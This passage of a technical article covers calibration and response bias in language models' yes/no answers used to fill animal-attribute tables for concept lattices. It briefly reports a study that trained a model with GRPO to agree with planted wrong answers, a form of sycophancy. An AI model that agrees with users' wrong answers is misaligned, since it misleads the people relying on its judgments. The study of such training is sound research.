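Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Moving the same answer from the user's message to the model's raised the probability of "true" by 16 percentage points on average, and by 7 to 31 points depending on the model, across the six tested. The same bias could affect the results when a researcher has a model list the features of a penguin and then verify them in the same conversation. It would be safer to verify them in a new conversation, with the features in the user's message.

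### What the reward encourages

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that can do no better than 60% on a question gets the highest average reward by always giving the more likely answer, rather than leaving 40% of its probability on the alternative.

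In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning calibrates them. They started with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it with each method on the same data. They then tested the resulting models on seven tasks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

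| Qwen3-4B | Average ECE | Average AUROC | ECE on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| as released | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.149 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.013 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.120 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.105 |

The results clearly support the claim about supervised fine-tuning. They don't show that GRPO or DPO damaged calibration further, because the ECE fell with both. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and the inflated confidence without making the confidence more informative. However, DPO made the ranking slightly worse. Another released model in the study, GLM-4 9B, had an ECE of only 0.037 on BoolQ, so poor calibration isn't inevitable in a tuned model.

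Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trace one cause of overconfidence to a detail of GRPO. They trained models to predict uncertain outcomes and used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome as the reward. On average, this reward is highest when the predicted probability matches the true one. In a simulation with 20 categories, each with its own rate of positive outcomes, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest value allowed. Its ECE was 0.239, while two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, had ECEs of at most 0.005. Qwen3-4B, trained to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell, had an ECE of 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other two methods.

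GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Once the predictions cluster above 0.5, the scores vary more after a negative outcome than after a positive one. The division then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than it shrinks the rewards, so training pushes the predictions even higher. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, the overconfidence disappeared.

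The models in this study wrote their probabilities as percentages, so the result may not carry over to the probability of a "yes" token. But it does suggest that a thresholded table might not show poor calibration. At a threshold of 0.5, every method was 67 or 68% accurate on the gene task. The overconfident model's crosses and blanks would therefore have been about as accurate as the others', though its graded values would have been badly wrong.

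Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report severe overconfidence after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model's parameters in conflicting directions, and report that separating the two objectives improves calibration while matching GRPO's accuracy. But reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a detectable loss of calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't establish that calibration collapsed, despite the paper's title.

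All these experiments used open models, most of them small. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Researchers who fill a table with a current commercial model will have to measure its calibration themselves.

### Odds stated in the prompt

A prompt can also state the odds. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* gives the example of drawing one marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the odds imply about 50.3%.

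The study tested twelve models on thousands of such prompts. A simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the stated odds than any model did. The tuned versions of the open models concentrated their probability much more than the pretrained versions did. The choice and order of colour words often mattered more than the numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

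Whether 99.7% is a mistake depends on the task. Someone who has to bet on a colour should choose red every time, but 99.7% is far too high as a prediction of which colour comes next in the story. The same ambiguity affects a table with a row for "bird". If the prompt states that 60% of the birds in a collection can fly, a yes-probability of 0.99 for "flies" may only mean that "yes" is the better single answer, so reading it as a proportion would be unwise.

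### Why sampling doesn't help

With one-word answers at temperature 1, the yes-frequency approaches the yes-probability, so it inherits any miscalibration. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of a frequency from n samples into two parts:

expected squared error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

For the penguin's "flies" cell, p is 0.40 and y is 0, since penguins don't fly. The expected squared error of the sampled frequency is 0.012 + 0.16 with 20 samples and 0.0024 + 0.16 with 100. More samples shrink only the first term. The second term, averaged over all cells, is the Brier score of the yes-probabilities, so on average the sampled frequencies can't have a lower expected squared error than the probabilities they estimate.

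Taking few samples makes calibration look worse. Suppose 100 cells all have a yes-probability of 0.80 and 80 of them are true, which is perfect calibration. With one sampled answer per cell, about 80 cells get a value of 1 and 20 get a value of 0. The share of true cells is still about 80% in both groups, so the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.32. Greedy decoding would give all 100 cells a value of 1, for an ECE of 0.20.

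### Free text and reasoning

When a model answers in sentences, the frequencies of its sampled answers need not match the probability of a first token, so they could in principle be better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

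Pretrained models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three related versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained model and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one further trained with DPO. Free text therefore seems to preserve a pretrained model's calibration, but there is little evidence that it corrects poor calibration in a post-trained model.

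With reasoning, pretrained models became underconfident in mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. Tuned models were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on harder ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to be well calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, which is difficult if the answer depends on a long calculation. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make that prediction for pretrained Qwen2.5 models, and the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Deciding whether penguins fly takes no long calculation, so on this account a pretrained model should be about as well calibrated when it answers directly as when it answers in a sentence. The study did not test this prediction, because it used open questions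 rather than yes-or-no questions about attributes.

### Recalibration on labelled cells

A researcher can correct miscalibrated values without changing the model. The procedure is to draw a random sample of cells, have people label them as true or false, and fit a curve that turns the model's values into the observed shares. A common choice has two parameters and works on the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

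In the invented table of 200 cells, a = 0.84 and b = −1.09 turn 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.10 into 0.05. Changing the temperature alone (the same formula with b = 0) can't do both, because lowering 0.95 to 0.80 takes a temperature of about 2.1, while lowering 0.10 to 0.05 takes one of about 0.75. Temperature only makes values more or less extreme, and these values are also biased toward "yes", which only b can correct.

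With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected table has the same crosses as before, because 0.80 is still above the threshold and 0.05 is still below it. A monotone correction keeps the cells in the same order, so it can change the crosses only in the way that moving the threshold would. Here a corrected value of 0.5 corresponds to an original value of 0.79, so the correction produces the same table as leaving the values alone and raising the threshold to 0.79. A cell at 0.70 would lose its cross either way.

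How much moving the threshold helps depends on how spread out the values are. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because the model was nearly always either very sure or very unsure. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%. If most false crosses in a table have values near 1, as most true ones do, moving the threshold will hardly help. Fine-tuning might help, but the table would then describe a different model.

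A few hundred labels can be enough to fit a single curve. Sahoo used 200 labelled MMLU questions to fit a correction called matrix scaling, which reduced the ECE on 800 other questions by 40 to 64%. Accuracy also rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, because with four options the correction can change which one has the highest probability. With only "yes" and "no", matrix scaling is normally monotone, so any gain in accuracy would again come from a better threshold.

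Correcting each attribute separately keeps the animals in the same order within each column, but it can change the table in ways that no single threshold on the original values could. Suppose the bat's "swims" cell has a value of 0.70 and the trout's "lays eggs" cell has 0.60, so both get a cross at a threshold of 0.5. According to the labels, the model's values for "swims" are generally too high and those for "lays eggs" are about right. The correction therefore lowers the bat's value to 0.45 and leaves the trout's at 0.60. The bat loses its cross, so the rule "swims implies lays eggs" now holds, and the trout keeps its cross. A single threshold high enough to remove the cross at 0.70 would also have removed the one at 0.60.

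Correcting each attribute separately takes many labels. If 200 labels are spread over 25 attributes, each attribute gets eight, and a share of 0.80 estimated from eight labels has a standard error of 0.14. A reasonable compromise is to fit one curve for the whole table and adjust it for each attribute only as far as that attribute's labels justify. The labelled cells also have to be typical of the table. If the researcher keeps only cells on which all the labellers agree, the correction will suit the easy cells and may fail on the disputed ones.

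Human labels are appropriate when the table should describe animals. When it should describe the model's beliefs, the labels should come from the model's own answers to other questions, such as whether young bats hatch. If a model consistently treats bats as egg-layers, its table should have a cross in the cell for bats and egg-laying, but calibrating to human labels would treat that cross as an error.

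## How the wording of the answer options moves the result

The penguin's 0.40 probability of "yes" came from asking "Can a penguin fly?" with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. The number can change if the researcher prints "no" before "yes", offers the letters A and B, or asks whether penguins are unable to fly, even though the subject is the same. Some of the change comes from how probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer. The rest is response bias, a tendency to favor an answer regardless of the question's content.

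### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) starts from a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a language model spreads its probability over everything it could write, and much of that probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. That can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". The different wordings, or surface forms, of the right answer compete for probability, and rare wordings lose the most.

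Their correction divides the probability of each answer by its probability without the question:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is unlikely after either prompt, but the question makes it many times more likely, so it gets a high score. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another, ARC Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

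The gains on yes-or-no questions were much less convincing. On BoolQ, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.0% for the largest model and fell from 58.5% to 53.5% for the smallest. Always giving the same answer would have scored 62.2%, so even the best of these results is poor.

"Yes" and "no" are both common words, so neither needs compensation for being rare. Adding up the spelling variants already removes the simplest competition, although the sum still leaves out "definitely" and "nope". In a yes/no cell, the division mainly removes the model's general bias towards one of the two words. Suppose the invented model answers "Can N/A fly?" with a probability of 0.20 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no". The penguin's scores are then 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, for "yes" and 0.45/0.40, or 1.125, for "no". After normalising, the cell's value is 0.57 instead of 0.40, so the penguin gets a cross.

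Dividing by the prior has the same effect as lowering the threshold for the "flies" column from 0.5 to 0.33. Whether that helps depends on why the model prefers "no". Most kinds of animal can't fly, so "no" is a reasonable guess about an unnamed one, and dividing by the prior discards that information. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that an answer that is right for many questions gets too low a score.

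They also show when competition can be ruled out. The probability that other wordings take from the listed options can't exceed the total probability outside those options. Competition therefore can't change the winner if

1 − P(all listed options) < P(leading option) − P(runner-up)

For the penguin, 0.25 of the probability lies outside the listed options and "no" leads by only 0.15, so the cell could change if most of the other openings meant "yes". If "no" had 0.60 and "yes" had 0.30, only 0.10 would lie outside and the lead would be 0.30, so the cell would stay blank whatever the other openings meant. A researcher can run this check on every cell without knowing any correct answers.

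Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Listing the options in the prompt greatly increased their total probability. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition between wordings of the same answer could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But a higher total didn't always bring higher accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially for OPT 30B and a mid-sized GPT-3 model, both trained only to predict text, when the prompt showed the options. A model can therefore pick up the answer format, and give the options a high total probability, without choosing the right one.

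Dividing by the prior helped when the prompt didn't show the answer options, and generally hurt the models that benefited from having the options in the prompt. A prompt for a table cell normally ends with "Answer yes or no", and most current models are instruction-tuned. Surface form competition is therefore a weak reason to apply the division to yes/no cells, and response bias is a better one.

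### Asking the reversed question

A model asked "Can a penguin fly? Answer yes or no" can produce the same "no" token for several reasons. It may be responding to the content of the question, but it may also favour the word "no", favour the option that comes last in the prompt, or tend to reject any claim it is asked about.

Asking both "Is a penguin able to fly?" and "Is a penguin unable to fly?" separates the effect of content from other influences on the answer. If content alone decided the answers, a model with a yes-probability of 0.40 for the first question would have 0.60 for the second. If it has 0.80 instead, something besides content favours "yes".

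Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives formulas for splitting such a pair. Let p₊ be the probability of an answer meaning that penguins fly when "yes" has that meaning, and p₋ the probability when "no" has it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The symmetric part, z, estimates the content and runs from −1 (penguins don't fly) to +1 (they do). The antisymmetric part, b, measures the pull toward "yes" and is 0 when the model's two answers mirror each other. For the penguin, p₊ is 0.40 and p₋ is 1 − 0.80, or 0.20, so z is −0.40 and b is +0.20. The researcher averages p₊ and p₋ to return z to the usual scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.30, so the cell stays blank.

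The same pair of questions can reveal the penguin's false cross under greedy decoding. If the greedy answer to both is "Yes", then z is 0 and b is 1. The two answers contradict each other, so the researcher knows to leave the cell open.

### The crossed design

A single reversal can't show how much of b comes from a bias toward a word, a position or a verdict. Huang separated the three in an experiment on 20 moral dilemmas, each a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. The experiment tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It used 1.35 million calls, each a fresh conversation with the answer sampled at temperature 1. The main results use 18 dilemmas, because two about veterinary medicine triggered refusals from some models.

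For the reversal, Huang changed one word, asking "Do you approve" or "Do you oppose" before the same course of action. Each question also appeared with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. If b₁ is the pull toward "yes" when "yes" comes first and b₂ the pull when "no" comes first, then

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

A preference for the first-printed option raises b₁ and lowers b₂, so it cancels out when the two are added. A preference for the word "yes" raises both, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

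The word term still doesn't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and independently varied the direction of the question, the meaning of the letters and their order. Averaging over the eight combinations leaves the verdict term, a preference for whichever letter means "yes".

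Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, both run without reasoning, gave very different results. Negative values in the table indicate a pull toward "no" or toward the option printed last. Luna's position term follows from the other two figures.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| pull toward "yes" when printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| position | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
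| verdict, measured with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Across questions and their reversals, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" roughly 95% of the time when "yes" came first and 75% when "no" came first, where the share of "no" answers is (1 − b)/2. Asking only whether the model approved of a course of action would therefore have suggested almost constant disapproval, while asking only whether it opposed the course would have suggested the opposite. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Huang obtained complete sets of usable yes/no answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons with this model.

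Luna's verdict term of +0.42 means it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time, averaged over all the combinations. It also favored "yes" with other pairs of labels, including 1 and 2. Huang concludes that reversing questions and swapping the order can make a model with a large hidden bias appear unbiased.

This conclusion is less worrying for someone filling a table with yes/no answers. In a yes/no question, the word "yes" and the affirmative verdict always go together, so Luna's word term of −0.03 already includes any pull toward the verdict. Either an opposite pull toward the word "no" cancelled the pull toward the verdict, or the pull toward the verdict arose only with the substitute labels. Either way, the yes/no answers had almost no net bias on average, and switching to letters would have introduced one. The verdict term also depended on how Huang reversed the question. When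 Huang changed the whole question instead of just "approve" and "oppose", the term shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero.

Almost every configuration showed some response bias. All 23 had at least one term whose confidence interval excluded zero, and 20 still did under a stricter test that allowed for the number of comparisons and ignored very small effects. The bias showed no pattern by model age or size. Reasoning reduced some of the bias. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's overall pull moved 0.70 closer to zero. But a low reasoning setting often had no effect because the model didn't reason at all, as happened in 99% of Claude Sonnet 5's calls.

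### Why close calls suffer most

The pull was largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where it clearly favoured one course. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and θ is the model's position on the dilemma, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The size of the pull is m, and s determines how gradually the answers change as θ moves from one side to the other. When θ is far from zero, both probabilities are close to 0 or both are close to 1, so the same pull hardly separates them.

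The penguin's two yes-probabilities, 0.40 and 0.80, correspond to a pull toward "yes" of 0.49 in log-odds. The same pull would raise a cell at 0.50 to 0.62, but a cell at 0.99 only to 0.994. Wording therefore changes the probability most in cells that are near 0.50.

It also means Huang's figures don't carry over to factual attributes. Moral dilemmas are supposed to be hard to decide, whereas a capable model should answer "Can a trout fly?" with little uncertainty. The study does show that sampling doesn't avoid wording effects, since all its answers were sampled.

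Leaving out the answer options worked better. Huang had the models state their decisions in their own words, and other models then classified the replies. In 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, both families of classifying models identified a decision for one course, and the two families never assigned a reply to opposite courses. The resulting positions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the rating scales, the same as the positions from the averaged yes/no questions. In the penguin example, one would ask the model for one sentence about whether penguins can fly and then classify that sentence.

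### Agreeing and saying "no"

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. He gave five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version offered two labels, for example "Valid" or "Void" in answer to "What kind of clause is this?" Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. The models gave one-word answers, sampled at temperature 1.

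The table shows how many of the 3,394 English answers accepted the statement in each version. In the last column, the accepting answer is "no".

| Model | Neutral labels | "Is it …?" | "Do you agree …?" | "Do you disagree …?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 269 |
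| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

Every model accepted the statement less often when "yes" and "no" replaced the neutral labels, so there is no sign of human-like acquiescence. Braun also concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The counts don't support that conclusion. A pull toward "no" should make the last column the largest, because "no" accepts the statement there, but that column is by far the smallest for four of the five models. Braun compared "no" answers to the "disagree" question with neutral answers that rejected the statement, although these have opposite meanings. Applying Huang's formula to the "agree" and "disagree" columns gives a pull toward "yes" of 0.20 to 0.30 for the first four models and almost none for GPT-4o. The models consistently rejected the statement more often than they did with neutral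 labels.

Part of that shift could come from the order of the labels, since the neutral version always named the accepting option first and Braun didn't test the reverse order. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Moving from neutral labels to a yes/no question more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's rejections in German but reduced GPT-4o's by 24%.

The choice between the two forms still matters for a table. "Does a bat lay eggs or bear live young?" offers both options neutrally, while "Does a bat lay eggs?" suggests one of them and might yield fewer crosses.

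Other studies find no common direction either. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) report a moderate lean toward "no" on yes/no questions across 12 open models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on what follows from statements with words such as "probably" and "might". They compared each model's accuracy when the right answer was "yes" with its accuracy when the right answer was "no". The difference ranged from 84 percentage points in favour of "yes" for the smallest Qwen3 model to 66 points in favour of "no" for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Only nine models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for the model and prompt they use.

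### True or false instead of yes or no

Changing only the answer words can also have a large effect. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of 300 school mathematics problems, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The table gives the model's accuracy under greedy decoding.

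| Form of the prompt | "True or False" | "Yes or No" |
|---|---|---|
| question | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| question, solve the problem first | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| statement | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| statement, solve the problem first | 82.3% | 87.7% |

These figures appear to cover only correct proposed answers, since the "True or False" results match those Song and colleagues report for that case. If so, 49.0% is the share of correct answers that the model accepted. The model may simply have answered "no" more readily, which would also have helped it reject wrong answers, but the comparison includes no wrong answers. In an object-attribute table, a change like this would remove true crosses and perhaps some false ones.

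*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of study, found no such effect. It looked for directions in a model's internal activations that control whether the model accepts a factual statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Adding or removing such a direction, known as steering, can flip the model's answer. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with lower-case forms or with "true" and "false" did not significantly change how often steering worked.

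The two results are compatible. The answer words matter least when a model finds one answer much more likely than the other, and Yu and colleagues used simple facts that their models almost always judged correctly. GPT-3.5 often chose its answer before working out the problem and was probably close to guessing. Telling it to solve the problem first nearly removed the difference for questions, as this explanation predicts, although for statements a smaller difference in the other direction remained. Yu and colleagues also measured whether a strong intervention succeeded, which doesn't reveal small shifts in the answers beforehand. Their models were newer and could choose only between the two answer tokens, which may also have contributed to the different results.

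This suggests that, in a table of animals, "true" and "yes" will usually give the same cell value when the model assigns a high probability to one answer. Both wordings are worth trying for obscure animals and borderline attributes.

### Wording the reversed question

A reversed question helps only if the model understands the negation, and small differences in wording can greatly affect accuracy. Hasan and colleagues compared negation by prefix ("Is it incorrect that …?") with negation by a separate word ("Is it not correct that …?"). Average accuracy across 29 models was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell from 78.5% with the prefix to 17.5% with "not", and the share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

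English speakers often use "Is it not correct that penguins swim?" to invite agreement, and "yes" means penguins do swim. Literal scoring marks a model wrong for following this convention. So "Is a penguin unable to fly?" is a better reversal than "Can a penguin not fly?" or "Can't a penguin fly?"

Models were less accurate on negated questions than on plain ones, even when the negation was well worded. Accuracy was 68 to 71% for the five plain forms and 49 to 58% for the negated forms, except for "Does it not follow that …?", which scored 29%. These were logic problems, and many of the models were small, so the gap may be narrower for simple facts. But if a model handles negation badly, averaging its answers to the original and reversed wordings replaces a response bias with a comprehension error. Testing the reversed wording on a few animals with well-known attributes would reveal this.

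The two questions also have to be true opposites. "Able to fly" and "unable to fly" cover every animal, but "large" and "small" leave out medium-sized ones. A model can consistently answer "no" to both "Is a penguin large?" and "Is a penguin small?", and the formula would wrongly count this as a bias toward "no".

### Corrections and their gains

Several corrections work by subtracting the model's general preference for an answer word. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates the preference from questions without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string in place of the question. It then divides it out:

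corrected score(answer) = P(answer | question) / average P(answer | empty questions)

Batch calibration estimates the preference from the real questions instead, by averaging each answer's logprob over a batch of them. Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, is similar but takes the average over a calibration set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer:

corrected score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − average log P(answer | calibration questions)

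About 100 calibration questions were enough for stable results. The table shows the effect of each of the three methods on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The property questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", are the closest to table cells.

| Questions | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| properties | pretrained | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
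| properties | instruction-tuned | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| arithmetic | pretrained | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| arithmetic | instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| reading comprehension | pretrained | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| reading comprehension | instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

The pretrained version gained the most because it had the most bias to remove. On the property questions, it gave one of the two answers about 68% of the time, although "yes" was correct for half the questions. The instruction-tuned version gave one answer about 54% of the time, so it had almost no bias to remove.

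With only "yes" and "no", each of the three methods shifts every log-odds by the same amount, so each is a way of finding a better threshold. They differ in what they assume about the table. Batch calibration puts the threshold at the average log-odds of the batch, which is sensible when about half the cells are true, as in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests. Suppose that 10% of the cells are true, and that true cells have an average log-odds of +3 and false ones −3. The average over the table is then −2.4, so every cell with a yes-probability above 0.08 would get a cross. A balanced calibration set would have an average log-odds of 0 and leave the threshold at 0.5, but someone has to label the calibration questions.

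The corrections don't transfer well. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. Corrections met this standard in 22% of transfers to another dataset and 10% of transfers to another model or prompt. A researcher who rewords the questions therefore has to estimate the correction again. The calibration questions should also cover every attribute, because a bias tied to one attribute's wording shifts that whole column.

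Averaging over a question and its reversal needs no labels and corrects each cell separately:

corrected value = [P(yes | question) + 1 − P(yes | reversed question)] / 2

For the penguin, this is (0.40 + 0.20)/2, or 0.30. If the pull adds a constant to the log-odds, as in Huang's curve, averaging the log-odds of the two values is more exact and gives 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the two methods always agree on whether the cell gets a cross. Repeating both questions with "no" printed first also cancels a constant pull toward a position, but takes four questions per cell, or 64 for the animal table. Huang's dilemmas have no correct answers, so they can't be used to measure how much averaging improves accuracy. The study's evidence for averaging is that the averaged answers agree with the rating scales and the free-text decisions.

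Contextual calibration, batch calibration and RBCorr all need token probabilities. Reversing the question, swapping the order and classifying free text work equally well on sampled answers. A researcher who draws many samples can imitate the first three methods by moving the threshold on the frequency of "yes", provided the frequencies aren't nearly all 0 or 1.

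## How cell errors change the concepts and rules

An unlucky sample, a greedy answer or a biased wording can each put a cross in the penguin's "flies" cell. This one wrong cell out of 16 reduces the nine concepts to six and makes a false rule valid.

### One wrong cross

With the false cross, the penguin has all four attributes. Three concepts stay the same: the one with all four animals, the one with the three egg-layers, and the one with the penguin and the trout. The other six merge in pairs.

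| Two concepts before | One concept after |
|---|---|
| eagle, penguin, bat: has wings<br>eagle, bat: has wings, flies | eagle, penguin, bat: has wings, flies |
| eagle, penguin: has wings, lays eggs<br>eagle: has wings, flies, lays eggs | eagle, penguin: has wings, flies, lays eggs |
| penguin: has wings, lays eggs, swims<br>no animal: all four attributes | penguin: all four attributes |

In the first row, the eagle, the penguin and the bat used to share only wings. Now they also share flying, so "has wings" is no longer the full list of what they have in common, and the eagle and the bat are no longer the only animals that have wings and fly. Neither pair of sets is a formal concept any more, and one new concept replaces both.

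The penguin was the only counterexample to "wings implies flies", so that rule now holds. "Flies implies wings" already held. The two columns are therefore identical, and no concept in the lattice includes one attribute without the other.

The rules also explain the number of intents. Felde and Stumme (2022) note in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* that the intents of a table are exactly the sets of attributes that respect all its rules. Before the error, "flies implies wings" allows three combinations of those two attributes: neither, wings alone, or both. "Swims implies lays eggs" also allows three, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 intents. After the error, wings and flying occur together or not at all, which leaves 2 × 3 = 6 intents.

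The other 15 possible single errors have different effects.

| Concepts after the error | Cells with this effect | Example | A rule that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | penguin gains "flies" | "wings implies flies" becomes valid |
| 8 | 6 | bat loses "flies" | "flies implies lays eggs" becomes valid |
| 9 | 2 | penguin loses "lays eggs" | "swims implies lays eggs" fails |
| 12 | 2 | bat gains "swims" | "swims implies lays eggs" fails |

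Every one of the 16 errors changes the set of valid rules, even when the number of concepts stays at nine. A missing cross can create a false rule. If the bat loses its cross for flying, the eagle is the only flier left, and since it lays eggs, the table now supports the false rule that everything that flies lays eggs.

After correcting a cell, we can update the lattice instead of rebuilding it. Kauer and Krupka (2014), in *Removing an Incidence from a Formal Context*, work out which concepts change when a single cross is removed and give algorithms for the update. Only concepts that include both the animal and the attribute can change. In the six-concept table, three concepts include both the penguin and flying, and removing the false cross splits each of them in two.

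### Errors in larger tables

The false cross made the small lattice smaller, but Klimushkin, Obiedkov and Roth (2010) report in *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts* that lattices built on noisy data tend to be large and hard to interpret. An extreme, invented example shows how errors can add concepts. If ten animals all have the same ten attributes, the table has one concept. If each animal then loses the cross for a different attribute, every subset of the ten attributes is exactly what some group of animals shares. Ten wrong cells out of 100 have then turned one concept into 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Random errors rarely form such a regular pattern, but when missing crosses fall in different rows and columns of a filled block, each one doubles the number of concepts within that block.

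True rules with many supporting objects are easily lost. Suppose a table contains 100 flying animals, all of them winged, and the model has an independent 1% chance of missing each cross for wings. "Flies implies wings" survives only if all 100 cells are right, which happens 37% of the time. A false rule with several counterexamples is less likely to be accepted. If four winged animals can't fly and each has an independent 5% chance of a false cross for flying, "wings implies flies" is accepted only if all four get one, which happens about six times in a million.

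### How many samples a cell needs

Sampled answers add random error of their own. The following invented yes-probabilities for the animal table include the penguin's 0.40 for flying.

| | has wings | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| penguin | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| bat | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| trout | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

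A threshold of 0.5 gives the correct table. But suppose the researcher sees only text and samples one answer per cell at temperature 1. The false rule "wings implies flies" fails if any animal gets a cross for wings and a blank for flying. The penguin has a 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51 chance of getting this combination. The false rule holds in 46% of sampled tables, which is the product of each of the four animals' chances of not getting the combination. The true rules "flies implies wings" and "swims implies lays eggs" hold in only 85% and 71% of the tables.

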